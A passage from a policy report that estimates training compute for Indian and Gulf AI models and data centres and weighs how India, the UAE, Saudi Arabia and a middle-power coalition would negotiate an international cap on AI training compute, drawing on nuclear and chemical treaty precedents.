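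Private companies are buying those newer chips. AM Intelligence, set up by the founders of the energy company Greenko, has ordered 9,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips for Hyderabad, according to Business Standard's *AMI orders 9,000 NVIDIA Rubin GPUs, plans $8 bn capex* (2026). If they are as fast as those in Noetra's planned Japanese computer, they could complete a run of about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The company will rent out the chips, so any large run on them might be for a foreign customer.

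### Sarvam and BharatGen

By August 2026 the Mission had chosen 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 of them for large multimodal models and eight for small language models, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The first winner was Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up. The government picked it from 67 applicants and gave it access to 4,096 H100s for six months (Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*).

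That was the largest allocation among the first four companies, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. The other three were Soket, Gnani and Gan AI. In 2025, the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser said that Soket planned to build a 120-billion-parameter model and Gnani a 14-billion-parameter voice model.

Sarvam's computing bill was Rs 246.71 crore, of which the subsidy covered 40%. The bill was for 4,096 chips over six months, or about Rs 138 per chip per hour, which matches the H100's auction price. In return for the compute, the state is due to take a 1–2% stake in Sarvam (Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*).

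With those chips Sarvam could have completed a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, just over the EU's threshold. Its actual runs were much smaller. The company released two models in early 2026, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Both are mixture-of-experts models, like SK Telecom's. Sarvam's own documentation gives the larger one 10.3 billion active parameters and 12 trillion training tokens, so the rule of thumb used for the Korean models gives

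6 × (10.3 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) ≈ 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Reinforcement learning would add to this. But even if the model had used all 105 billion parameters for every token, the total would have been about 7.6 × 10^24, still below 10^25.

BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, is more ambitious. Its Param2 model, also from early 2026, has 17 billion parameters, but PIB, the government's press office, describes plans for models with up to trillions of parameters. The table is based on the assumption that a trillion-parameter version would use a tenth of its parameters for each token, as Sarvam's larger model does.

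| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10^23 | 2% |
| Sarvam 105B | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10^23 | 7% |
| BharatGen Param2, at most | 17 billion | 16 trillion, assumed | 1.6 × 10^24 | 16% |
| BharatGen, trillion parameters | 100 billion, assumed | 15 trillion, assumed | 9 × 10^24 | 90% |

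Sarvam's larger model would fall below even the 10^24 FLOP threshold of MIRI's proposed ban, though it would still need the inspectors' approval. The ban would have stopped both of SK Telecom's models.

Indian training runs are small for reasons other than money. One H100 delivers about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP an hour at 35% utilisation, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7.9 million GPU hours. At the unsubsidised rate of Rs 140 an hour, that costs Rs 111 crore, about 1% of the Mission's budget. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 11%. Sahdev thinks data is scarcer than compute, since India has 22 scheduled languages and hundreds of others. He criticises the Mission for spending over 40% of its money on compute. If he is right, Indian developers could stay below 10^25 FLOP for years even without a treaty.

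### Two treaties India refused

Under the NPT, only the five states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member had to renounce the weapons and accept inspections, while the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. India had not tested a device by the cutoff, so it could only ever have joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

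The government set out its reasons for rejecting the Non-Proliferation Treaty in *Evolution of India's Nuclear Policy*, a paper it laid before Parliament in May 1998. In 1965, India and a few other non-aligned states had proposed that the nuclear powers give up their arsenals if other countries built none. According to the paper, the 1968 treaty dropped this balance, and no country would give India the security guarantees it sought in the 1960s after China's first nuclear test. When members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, India objected that they had made the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent. Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to the prime minister, called the result "nuclear apartheid".

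The paper appeared about two weeks after India had tested five nuclear devices, so India had good reason to present its refusal as principled. But Indian diplomats had been making the same argument at the Geneva disarmament talks since the 1960s. The part about guarantees suggests that India might have accepted an unequal treaty if another country had protected it from China.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is a closer precedent for a compute cap because it bans nuclear explosions for every member, with no cut-off date or privileged class. India still called it unequal. The United States had carried out more than a thousand tests and could maintain its weapons using the data and computer simulations, whereas India had tested once, in 1974. India also wanted the treaty tied to a timetable for disarmament. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the United Nations that India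 would not sign "not now, nor later". After its 1998 tests, India announced a voluntary moratorium, which imposed much the same restriction, but it did not accept the treaty.

### The same complaint about compute

India objected to the NPT because it put the heavier burden on states without nuclear weapons. That objection doesn't apply well to a compute cap of 10^25 FLOP, which would fall mainly on American companies and a few in China and France, and would not require any Indian model to change.

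India's objection to the test ban would apply almost completely to an AI treaty that let the leaders keep the models they have already trained, as MIRI's draft would. The American companies would be in the position of the United States in 1996. They would have finished their large training runs and could keep learning from the results, while everyone else agreed not to start.

This should be less serious for India with AI than with nuclear weapons, because warheads keep their military value for decades, while an AI model falls behind within a few years as training methods improve. Under a fixed cap, Indian developers could therefore catch up with models that had once needed much larger training runs, and the leaders' privilege would fade. It would last only if the treaty lowered the cap as methods improved, or restricted research into better methods, as MIRI's draft would. Those safety provisions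 would make a strict treaty unequal for India.

India would also object to MIRI's American-Chinese council and inspectors. Chinese and Indian soldiers killed one another on the disputed border in 2020, and India then banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. An Indian government would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials inspect Sarvam's code.

### Chemical weapons

India ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on 3 September 1996, a week before it voted against the nuclear test ban at the United Nations. The convention bans chemical weapons for everybody and requires states that have them to destroy them under inspection by a deadline. In 1997 India declared 1,044 tonnes of sulphur mustard, although it had said in a 1992 joint declaration with Pakistan that it had no chemical weapons. It finished destroying the stock in 2009, well before Russia and the United States.

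The convention also sets quantity thresholds, much as a compute treaty would. A country may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, for purposes such as medical research. For common industrial chemicals that could be misused, a plant that makes over 30 tonnes a year must declare it, and one that makes over 200 tonnes may be inspected. India has a large chemical industry and accepted these rules. The governing council reserves seats for countries with such industries, and India has held one.

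India has accepted thresholds, inspections and a cap in one treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention. The closest compute proposal is Miotti's, which would ban possessing large models as well as training them. On equality alone, India ought to prefer it to MIRI's. But India did not rely on imported chemical weapons, whereas its software industry and hundreds of millions of its citizens use American AI. A treaty equal enough to meet India's old objection to unequal treaties would take those models away from them.

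### The Delhi summit and the guidelines

In February 2026, India hosted the fourth in the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Impact Summit. Its declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) contains no compute figure and no definition of intolerable risk, though ministers at the Seoul summit had promised to work on such a definition. The section on security recommends "industry-led voluntary measures", and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in the fairly short text.

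The declaration stresses access, calling for AI resources to be affordable enough for "all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI". Its signatories also take note of a charter, again voluntary, on spreading those resources more widely. The United States, China and Britain all signed, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* puts the final count at 91 countries and organisations. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris text a year earlier. India won their support with a declaration that imposed no obligations, so it is poor evidence of what India would demand if members had to give something up.

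Domestic policy is similar. The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the IT ministry published in November 2025, advise against a new AI law for now and rely on existing laws. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". The guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents and give India's AI Safety Institute a role in testing, but set no compute threshold.

The government once tried something like licensing. In March 2024 the ministry told platforms to get its permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement within about two weeks. The requirement covered release rather than training, but its withdrawal suggests that a treaty requiring India to license training would meet domestic opposition.

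India has also stayed out of the Council of Europe's AI convention, the only binding international AI treaty. Schwab and colleagues point out that no South Asian state helped negotiate it. India could still sign, but it has rarely been keen to accept rules that others wrote.

### Xi's offer in New Delhi

India chaired the BRICS group of emerging economies in 2026 and hosted its summit that September. The same weekend that President Trump rejected a slowdown, President Xi offered the group an alternative to American AI. He said China would support a BRICS open-source AI community, with cooperation on large language models and training programmes (Raj (2026), in *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push*). He also invited members to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led body of nearly 30 countries.

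This was a concrete offer for a state that wants access, but India did not publicly accept it. Jagran's *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026) reported that day that India had yet to respond. *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S*, a summary from the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform, reports that the joint declaration did not explicitly endorse the plan. It also mentions official Chinese commentary in favour of restricting the most powerful features of AI models. An open-source network on those terms would give India models that lag behind the most advanced ones.

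Prime Minister Narendra Modi, sitting beside Xi, warned against the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals" without naming a country (IANS's *BRICS Summit* (2026)). Washington had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models three months earlier, and China has restricted exports of rare earths, so the phrase fits both. According to Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026), India used its February summit to propose a path between the two.

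India leans towards the United States on hardware. It joined Pax Silica during the February summit, and almost all its chips are American designs. But it has reason to doubt its place in any American system. In January 2025 the Biden administration exempted 18 allies, including France, South Korea, Britain and Japan, from national limits on advanced chips, but left India subject to them. The Trump administration scrapped the rule four months later, before it took effect, but a nuclear power had again excluded India from a favoured group.

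BRICS texts show the kind of forum India would prefer. In a July 2025 statement, BRICS leaders called for AI governance that works under national regulation and the UN Charter, respects sovereignty and represents the Global South. The 2026 declaration, reprinted in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), reaffirms "sovereign equality" and calls for more say for developing countries. India drafted neither text alone, and China signed both, though MIRI's draft would make it one of the two privileged members.

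### A number, or a guarantee

India could press for a high threshold to protect its own projects, a low one to restrain the leaders, or guaranteed access in return for accepting whatever threshold the others chose. Its record most clearly suggests that it would seek access.

The best precedent is again nuclear. The United States agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for the Tarapur power station near Mumbai, but stopped after India's 1974 test and a stricter American law in 1978. In 2008, the countries that control nuclear exports gave India a special exemption in return for international inspection of its civil reactors, but not its weapons programme. India still refused to sign the NPT, which had shut it out, and insisted on assurances of uninterrupted fuel supply and the right to stockpile fuel.

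In a compute treaty, the equivalent would be a guaranteed right to buy chips and use the leaders' models, with compensation for cut-offs like the one in June. If those models are as dangerous as the treaty's drafters believe, giving India their weights would defeat the treaty's purpose. Access through jointly supervised data centres in India would be easier to grant, but American companies could still withdraw it. India learned from Tarapur that a change in the supplier's law can override a supply contract, so it would want the guarantee written into the treaty itself.

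India could accept a wide range of caps. With the usual margin of 2.2 for errors in estimates, a cap of about 1.6 × 10^24 would cover Sarvam's present models, and one of 2 × 10^25 would cover a trillion-parameter model from BharatGen. Any cap from there to 4.5 × 10^26 would restrain leaders who train at 10^27. If leaders train at 10^26, the upper limit would fall to 4.5 × 10^25, which would still leave India room that France and Japan don't have. Indian negotiators might still ask for 10^26, because a lower cap would limit a country of 1.4 billion people on the basis of what a few start-ups had done by 2026. In 1968, India refused to give up its option to build nuclear weapons, six years before its first nuclear test.

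India would probably accept a requirement to report training runs above 10^25 FLOP to a United Nations body, but would resist licensing by any body on which it had no seat. It would be more likely to sign a cap if the leading states had to give something up by a fixed date, or if the treaty guaranteed it access to chips and models. Confidence is high that India would reject a council of two states, and moderate that it would accept a cap in exchange for that access, but any specific threshold is a guess. If the terms were bad, India could stay out of the treaty and still keep its runs below the cap, as it has refrained from nuclear tests without signing the test ban treaty. For several years, this would require it to give up almost nothing.

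## The UAE and Saudi Arabia: large data centres that run on American permission

The UAE and Saudi Arabia train their own models, but they have put far more money into data centres, and American companies will use much of the capacity. The US government decides who in the two countries may receive advanced chips. Because the two countries' own models are small, a treaty threshold would affect them mainly through the companies that rent their data centres.

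### Stargate UAE

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the finished campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

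The project is led by G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser. G42 is building the first phase, Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion that OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle will operate. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE agreed in return to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

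The first 200 megawatts are late or nearly late. In January 2026 G42 expected its first chips within months, according to ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave 2026 as the expected opening date. G42 does not appear to have said publicly how many chips it has received. Microsoft has disclosed more about its own data centres in the UAE. In November 2025 it said it had installed the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there and had licences for 60,400 more. Together those have about the computing power of 25,000 H100s.

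The war with Iran has changed the plan. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reports that the first phase will probably go ahead on its present site with more protection, while the other four gigawatts will probably be spread across the country. Officials are considering underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data.

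### Humain

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched the AI company Humain in May 2025. Humain builds data centres, sells AI products and develops the Arabic model ALLaM. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) reports that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), a Saudi business newspaper, put Humain's planned capacity at more than six gigawatts and said the company was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors for data centres.

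Humain's cluster of AMD MI355X chips went live in August 2026 and began serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Its larger Nvidia projects will come later. In October Humain announced about 27,000 more Nvidia chips, which will need up to 84 megawatts. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that Blackwell chips are due from late 2026 and the newer Rubin chips in 2027.

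Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) describes a 360-megawatt campus that should open in stages from the end of 2027. Humain also plans a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's company xAI.

### Whose compute it is

A data centre in Saudi Arabia adds to what the country could train only if a Saudi developer can use it. Humain's October expansion is the clearest example. If its 27,000 chips are Blackwells, together they could complete a training run of about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, by the usual formula. But 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That leaves Humain about 11,000 chips, enough for a run of about 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the Californian and Korean threshold. Humain also wants to rent some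 of those chips to businesses.

The table applies the same calculation to the other projects. It assumes Blackwell chips throughout and the same power per chip as for Mistral's data centres, about 2.9 kilowatts. Humain's own figures imply about 3.1 kilowatts.

| Project | Power | Approximate chips | Largest feasible run in 90 days (FLOP) | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first stage | 200 MW | 69,000 | 4.7 × 10^26 | OpenAI |
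| Stargate UAE, complete | 1 GW | 345,000 | 2.3 × 10^27 | OpenAI |
| Humain's October expansion | 84 MW | 27,000 | 1.8 × 10^26 | American customer, 50 MW |
| Humain's Neom campus | 360 MW | 124,000 | 8.5 × 10^26 | Nebius, up to 50 MW |
| Humain and xAI | 500 MW | 173,000 | 1.2 × 10^27 | xAI |

Nebius is a Dutch cloud company that rents out computing, so its customers could be from anywhere. Its agreement with Humain is only preliminary. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI were discussing tenancies in the rest of the Abu Dhabi campus in September 2025, but none had signed, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025).

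Press reports in May 2025 said that about a fifth of the chips in the UAE deal, some 100,000 a year, would go to G42 and the rest to American companies. G42's share may not all be for Emirati use. ServerNews links the first shipments to G42 to the opening of Stargate UAE, where OpenAI is the main tenant.

The host has physical custody of all these machines, and Leicht points out that a Gulf state could seize its tenants' chips and change sides in a conflict between the United States and China. He estimated that the UAE might have two million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 if everything went well, enough to matter at a critical moment. He calls seizing them in peacetime "strategic suicide", because the chips wear out and the replacements come from the United States. The UAE is also far short of his best case. The chips that Washington approved for G42 in November 2025 amount to about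 88,000 H100s, or 4% of it.

### Permission with an expiry date

The United States has restricted chip sales to the UAE since 2023 because it fears that China could obtain them through intermediaries. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that, under President Biden, G42 agreed to cut its ties with the Chinese technology company Huawei so that a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft could proceed.

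The largest approval so far came on 19 November 2025, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington. The Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, as Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, recounts. It made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements. The GB300 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so each allocation is worth

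35,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP

That is over twice the compute threshold in Californian and Korean law. The figure could be twice as high, because Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two graphics processors, and ServerNews describes the allocation as 35,000 systems. Either way, the allocation is a small part of what the companies want. Humain had said earlier that day it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times its allocation.

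In February 2026 G42 built monitoring to American specifications into its data centres, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. In July the Commerce Department issued a rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), that lets three groups in the UAE receive advanced AI chips without a licence. They are government agencies, including the armed forces; G42 and its subsidiary Core42; and eight American companies, among them OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list, though other companies can apply.

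The approval for G42 and Core42 ends automatically on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, a summary by Skadden lawyers (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), gives the date as 10 April. The Next Web reports that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. If they do, the UAE's national champion will keep its chips but become majority American-owned.

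The government agencies' approval has no such deadline, so the agencies have the steadier route to chips. But the rule excludes state-owned corporations and organisations that work for the agencies on contracts or grants, and Egan and colleagues stress that both the buyer and every end user need approval. This could affect the UAE's national models, Falcon and K2 (no relation to the Chinese model of the same name). The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body, develops Falcon, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence develops K2. The list names neither institution, so their access may depend on whether American officials count them as government agencies.

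Saudi Arabia got nothing comparable in July. It is outside the group of favoured countries that the UAE joined, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Humain still depends on individual licences, and the 27,000 chips it announced in October would use up most of the 2025 allocation.

The United States could also withdraw this new freedom. Freifeld reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule, citing a secret Emirati purchase of 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company and the risk that technology would leak to China. A future administration that shared her view could reverse the rule. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, and Hancock reports that members of Congress are using the upheaval to press for stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill.

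These controls already limit training in the Gulf without any treaty. With 35,000 chips, Humain's largest 90-day run is about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The licences don't mention FLOP, and Humain could exceed that figure by training for longer, but the effect resembles a cap on training compute. From a fast follower's point of view, the limit falls on the wrong party, because it restrains Humain but leaves xAI free to train whatever it likes in a Saudi data centre.

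### Small models beside large halls

The Gulf's own models are much smaller than its hardware would allow. The table uses the same rule of thumb as for the Korean models. Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, described the training data for its industrial model Metabrain as seven trillion "data points", which the table treats as tokens. The token counts for K2-V2 and ALLaM are assumptions.

| Model | Country | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
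|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | UAE | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| K2-V2 | UAE | 70 billion | 12 trillion, assumed | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| ALLaM 34B | Saudi Arabia | 34 billion | 10 trillion, assumed | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Metabrain | Saudi Arabia | 250 billion | 7 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The estimate for Metabrain matches Epoch AI's and puts the model just above the EU's threshold. The other three are well below it, and all four would be illegal under the 10^24 cap in MIRI's and Miotti's drafts. G42's 35,000 chips could train a model the size of K2-V2 in about two days.

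A shortage of domestic chips therefore does not explain why the models are small, at least from now on. The Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B on rented Amazon machines in 2023, when the UAE had little hardware of its own. In 2025 the university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model, by adapting a Chinese open model from Alibaba, although the UAE had just promised Washington that it would cut its AI ties with China. Skilled researchers are probably scarcer in the Gulf than chips. Leicht, who considers a lack of talent one of the main reasons countries fail to reach the frontier, saw little sign that the middle powers building data centres had a solution.

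### Would a cap empty the halls?

A cap on training compute could cost Gulf hosts rent from their tenants, because it would forbid the training runs for which a gigawatt cluster is best suited. Stargate UAE, once complete, could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 38 days. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the largest legal run would take it less than four days. OpenAI would then have little reason to pay for so many chips in one place, since a cluster a tenth as large could do that run in about 38 days.

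Most of the compute in an AI company's data centres goes to work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which around $2 billion went on running models for users (inference). Most of the rest went on research and experiments, and only a small part on the final training runs of released models. A cap of 10^26 operations per run would therefore leave inference and most experiments unaffected. Stargate UAE is also meant to provide inference locally. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said it would have the capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models.

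A cap could even help data centre owners by slowing the fall in their chips' value. That value drops quickly because each new generation makes larger runs affordable, and companies that want to stay at the frontier have to keep buying. If nobody could train above 10^26 FLOP, owners would be under less pressure to replace a working cluster, and $30 billion of equipment might earn money for longer. But customers might pay less for AI that improved more slowly.

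The draft treaties would affect inference very differently. Miotti's ban on using large models would stop nearly everything that OpenAI or xAI would want to run in the Gulf. MIRI's draft would let the data centres stay open, which the Gulf states could accept more easily, but American and Chinese inspectors would then visit buildings that hold Emirati government data.

A cap would also affect Gulf investors. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX already holds shares in OpenAI and xAI, and *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that regional funds were discussing joining a new financing round of $20–30 billion. If a cap lowered the returns investors expected from the leading companies, the UAE would lose money on its shares as well as its rents. Restraining those companies would cost Britain or India much less.

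### The host as enforcer

A treaty could place its duties on the state where a developer has its headquarters or on the state where the chips are. Under the first rule, the United States would supervise OpenAI's training runs in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE would have little to do. Under the second, Emirati officials would have to check what OpenAI was training and stop any run that reached the treaty's limit. The UAE would then be enforcing rules against its most important tenant while needing American permission to replace the chips.

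Shipping shows how this can go wrong. The country where a ship is registered must enforce safety and labour rules on board, wherever the owner lives. Because owners can choose the country, some states have attracted ships with low fees and lax inspections, and others have had to compensate by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports. Countries that compete for data centres would have a similar incentive to enforce rules loosely. Drafters could reduce the problem by making both the developer's state and the host state responsible.

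The UAE would be better prepared for enforcement than most hosts. The Federal Register notice records that American officials stationed in the country already work with the Emirati authorities on sensitive exports, and G42's new monitoring might be adapted to measure training runs. But the present arrangements serve Washington, and China would want inspectors it trusted more. The plan to disperse and bury data centres to protect them from missile attacks also makes verification harder, because inspectors prefer a few large sites that satellites can see.

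Saudi Arabia might have trouble enforcing rules inside some of its data centres. Its communications regulator published a draft law in April 2025 that would let foreign states operate "data embassies" in the kingdom under their own laws. If the final law keeps this provision, a treaty that relies on host states for enforcement would need special terms for these sites.

### Two nuclear bargains

Neither government appears to have stated what limit on training it would accept. Both signed the Bletchley declaration. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute signed the companies' commitments at Seoul, and G42 later published a safety framework based on what models can do in biology and cyberattacks. The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, often cites the Ottoman restrictions on the printing press as a warning of what happens to a region that regulates a new technology too heavily.

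The two countries' nuclear negotiations are better evidence of how each one bargains. In 2009 the UAE signed an agreement with the United States to give up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel on its territory, the two routes to material for a bomb. In return it got access to American nuclear technology, and it now has four working reactors built by a South Korean company. The United States also promised not to give any other country in the Middle East better terms. Saudi Arabia wanted reactors too but spent more than a decade refusing to give up enrichment.

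The UAE has followed the same approach with AI, giving up Huawei and allowing American monitoring in exchange for chips. It would probably accept a cap well above its own models if the treaty secured its chip supply and its right to host. Saudi Arabia would be harder to negotiate with, because it has less favourable access to protect and would probably object to any text that gave the UAE a better position. Its national model is also larger than the UAE's on present estimates, though only by a factor of two.

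### Hosts first, fast followers second

If only their own models mattered, both countries could accept a fairly low cap. With the usual margin of 2.2, the lowest cap each could comfortably accept is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for the UAE and 2.4 × 10^25 for Saudi Arabia. Any cap between those figures and 4.5 × 10^26 would restrain leaders who train at 10^27. On paper, the two countries are in much the same position as Britain and India.

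But their spending suggests they care more about hosting. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible export industry for the UAE. A cap within that range would bind several of the companies that would buy those services. Leicht thinks the Gulf's lasting advantage may be that it can get chips running quickly when other countries lack the power or the planning permission. That advantage is worth most when the leaders' demand for compute is growing without limit. Hosts therefore have reason to want either no cap or a threshold above their tenants' training runs, which for a completed Stargate UAE means more than 2 × 10^27.

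A strict treaty could still suit them if it let companies use large clusters only in a few certified facilities, because a country with a certified gigawatt of capacity and cheap energy could then charge more for access. The UAE might also offer to host an international laboratory of the kind Bilge's draft describes, though the Iranian attacks would weaken its case.

Both countries could easily accept reporting at 10^25 or 10^26, provided that developers filed the reports. They would want licences to go to the developer and be valid in any member state, because a separate licence for each location would give OpenAI a reason to train at home. They would probably oppose a cap for as long as the US government opposed it, and sign one soon after it signed, since it could otherwise stop the supply of chips. Confidence in that last prediction is high for the UAE and somewhat lower for Saudi Arabia.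 Winter-Levy and colleagues advise middle powers to build interdependence that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. Hosting American companies gives both countries some interdependence, but little freedom to disagree with the United States in a negotiation over thresholds.

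## Acting together: a coalition for a cap or a shared frontier project

None of the seven states can restrain the leaders or match their training runs alone, so researchers have proposed that such states act together. In one of the two most developed plans, a coalition would force everybody to stop short of superintelligence. In the other, the members would pool their resources to train a frontier model. The coalition would need a treaty threshold near 10^24 FLOP, while the joint project would need a threshold hundreds or thousands of times higher.

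### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

Alex Amadori and co-authors propose a coalition of middle powers that would stop anyone, including their own allies, from building superintelligence. They think the obvious alternative for a middle power caught in a race to superintelligence is to ally itself with a superpower and hope to keep its sovereignty after that superpower wins. They call this the "Vassal's Wager" and argue against it because the smaller ally could do nothing if the winner broke its word or lost control of its AI.

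Members would accept verification rules such as those in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, and then press other states to do the same. They would first control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a non-member continued dangerous research, the coalition would tighten the export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. The treaty would fix in advance which research triggers which penalty, so that all members act at once and no member faces retaliation alone. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

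Trade rules of this kind have worked before. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not trade certain chemicals with non-members, and the United States ratified the convention days before it took effect in 1997, partly because its chemical companies feared losing exports. Amadori and co-authors hope for the same effect on a larger scale. As the coalition grows, each superpower could badly hurt the other by joining, and the last one outside would face isolation.

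Members would face heavy restrictions, though. While the United States stayed out, Indian banks and Saudi ministries would be restricted in using American models for far longer than the 18 days of the June cut-off. Mistral, SK Telecom and Aramco could no longer do training runs as large as those they have already completed. To spare early signatories these restrictions while the coalition is still weak, the agreement would take effect only once its members accounted for at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population.

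### Which combinations would pass

The first test requires about $25.2 trillion, based on the world total in Voronoi's *The $126T Global Economy in One Giant Chart* (2026), which uses International Monetary Fund (IMF) projections. The IMF's October forecasts for 2026, reported in 凤凰网's *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越，降至全球第六* (2026), give Japan $4.34 trillion, Britain $4.27 trillion and India $4.06 trillion. Upstox (2026) gives France $3.6 trillion. *List of countries by GDP (nominal)* gives South Korea $1.94 trillion, Saudi Arabia $1.32 trillion and the UAE $0.60 trillion. The seven countries together have $20.1 trillion, or 16% of world GDP, so they would fail the test.

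They would pass the population test only because of India. Namma KPSC's *India* (2026) gives the country's GDP per head as $2,813, which implies a population of about 1.48 billion, nearly 18% of the world's 8.3 billion. The other six have roughly 360 million people between them.

The table adds other possible members. It takes the EU's combined GDP as about $22 trillion and its population as about 450 million.

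| Coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven states | 16% | 22% | No |
| The seven and Germany | 20.3% | 23% | Yes, barely |
| The EU and India | 21% | 23% | Yes |
| The seven and the rest of the EU | 31% | 27% | Yes |
| The same without India | 27% | 9% | No |

Adding Germany is enough only if no other country drops out. If the UAE, the smallest economy of the seven, refused to sign, the share would fall to 19.8%. These figures use market exchange rates. Using purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices, would more than double India's weight and bring the seven close to 20% without Germany.

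India matters more than any other country, since without it a coalition would have to recruit several countries the size of Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Russia was in a similar position with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which also had a double test of 55 countries and 55% of industrialised countries' emissions. After the United States withdrew in 2001, the Protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the EU had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. India could also ask for something in return, probably guaranteed access to chips and models, which a coalition without the superpowers would struggle to provide.

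The tests also don't measure whether a coalition could stop other countries from training. MIRI's researchers argue that a partial coalition can prevent superintelligence if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The EU and India together would have ASML's chip-printing machines but not the Taiwanese factories that use them or the American companies that design the chips. They could pass both tests and still be unable to stop China or the United States from training.

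### Pressure on one member at a time

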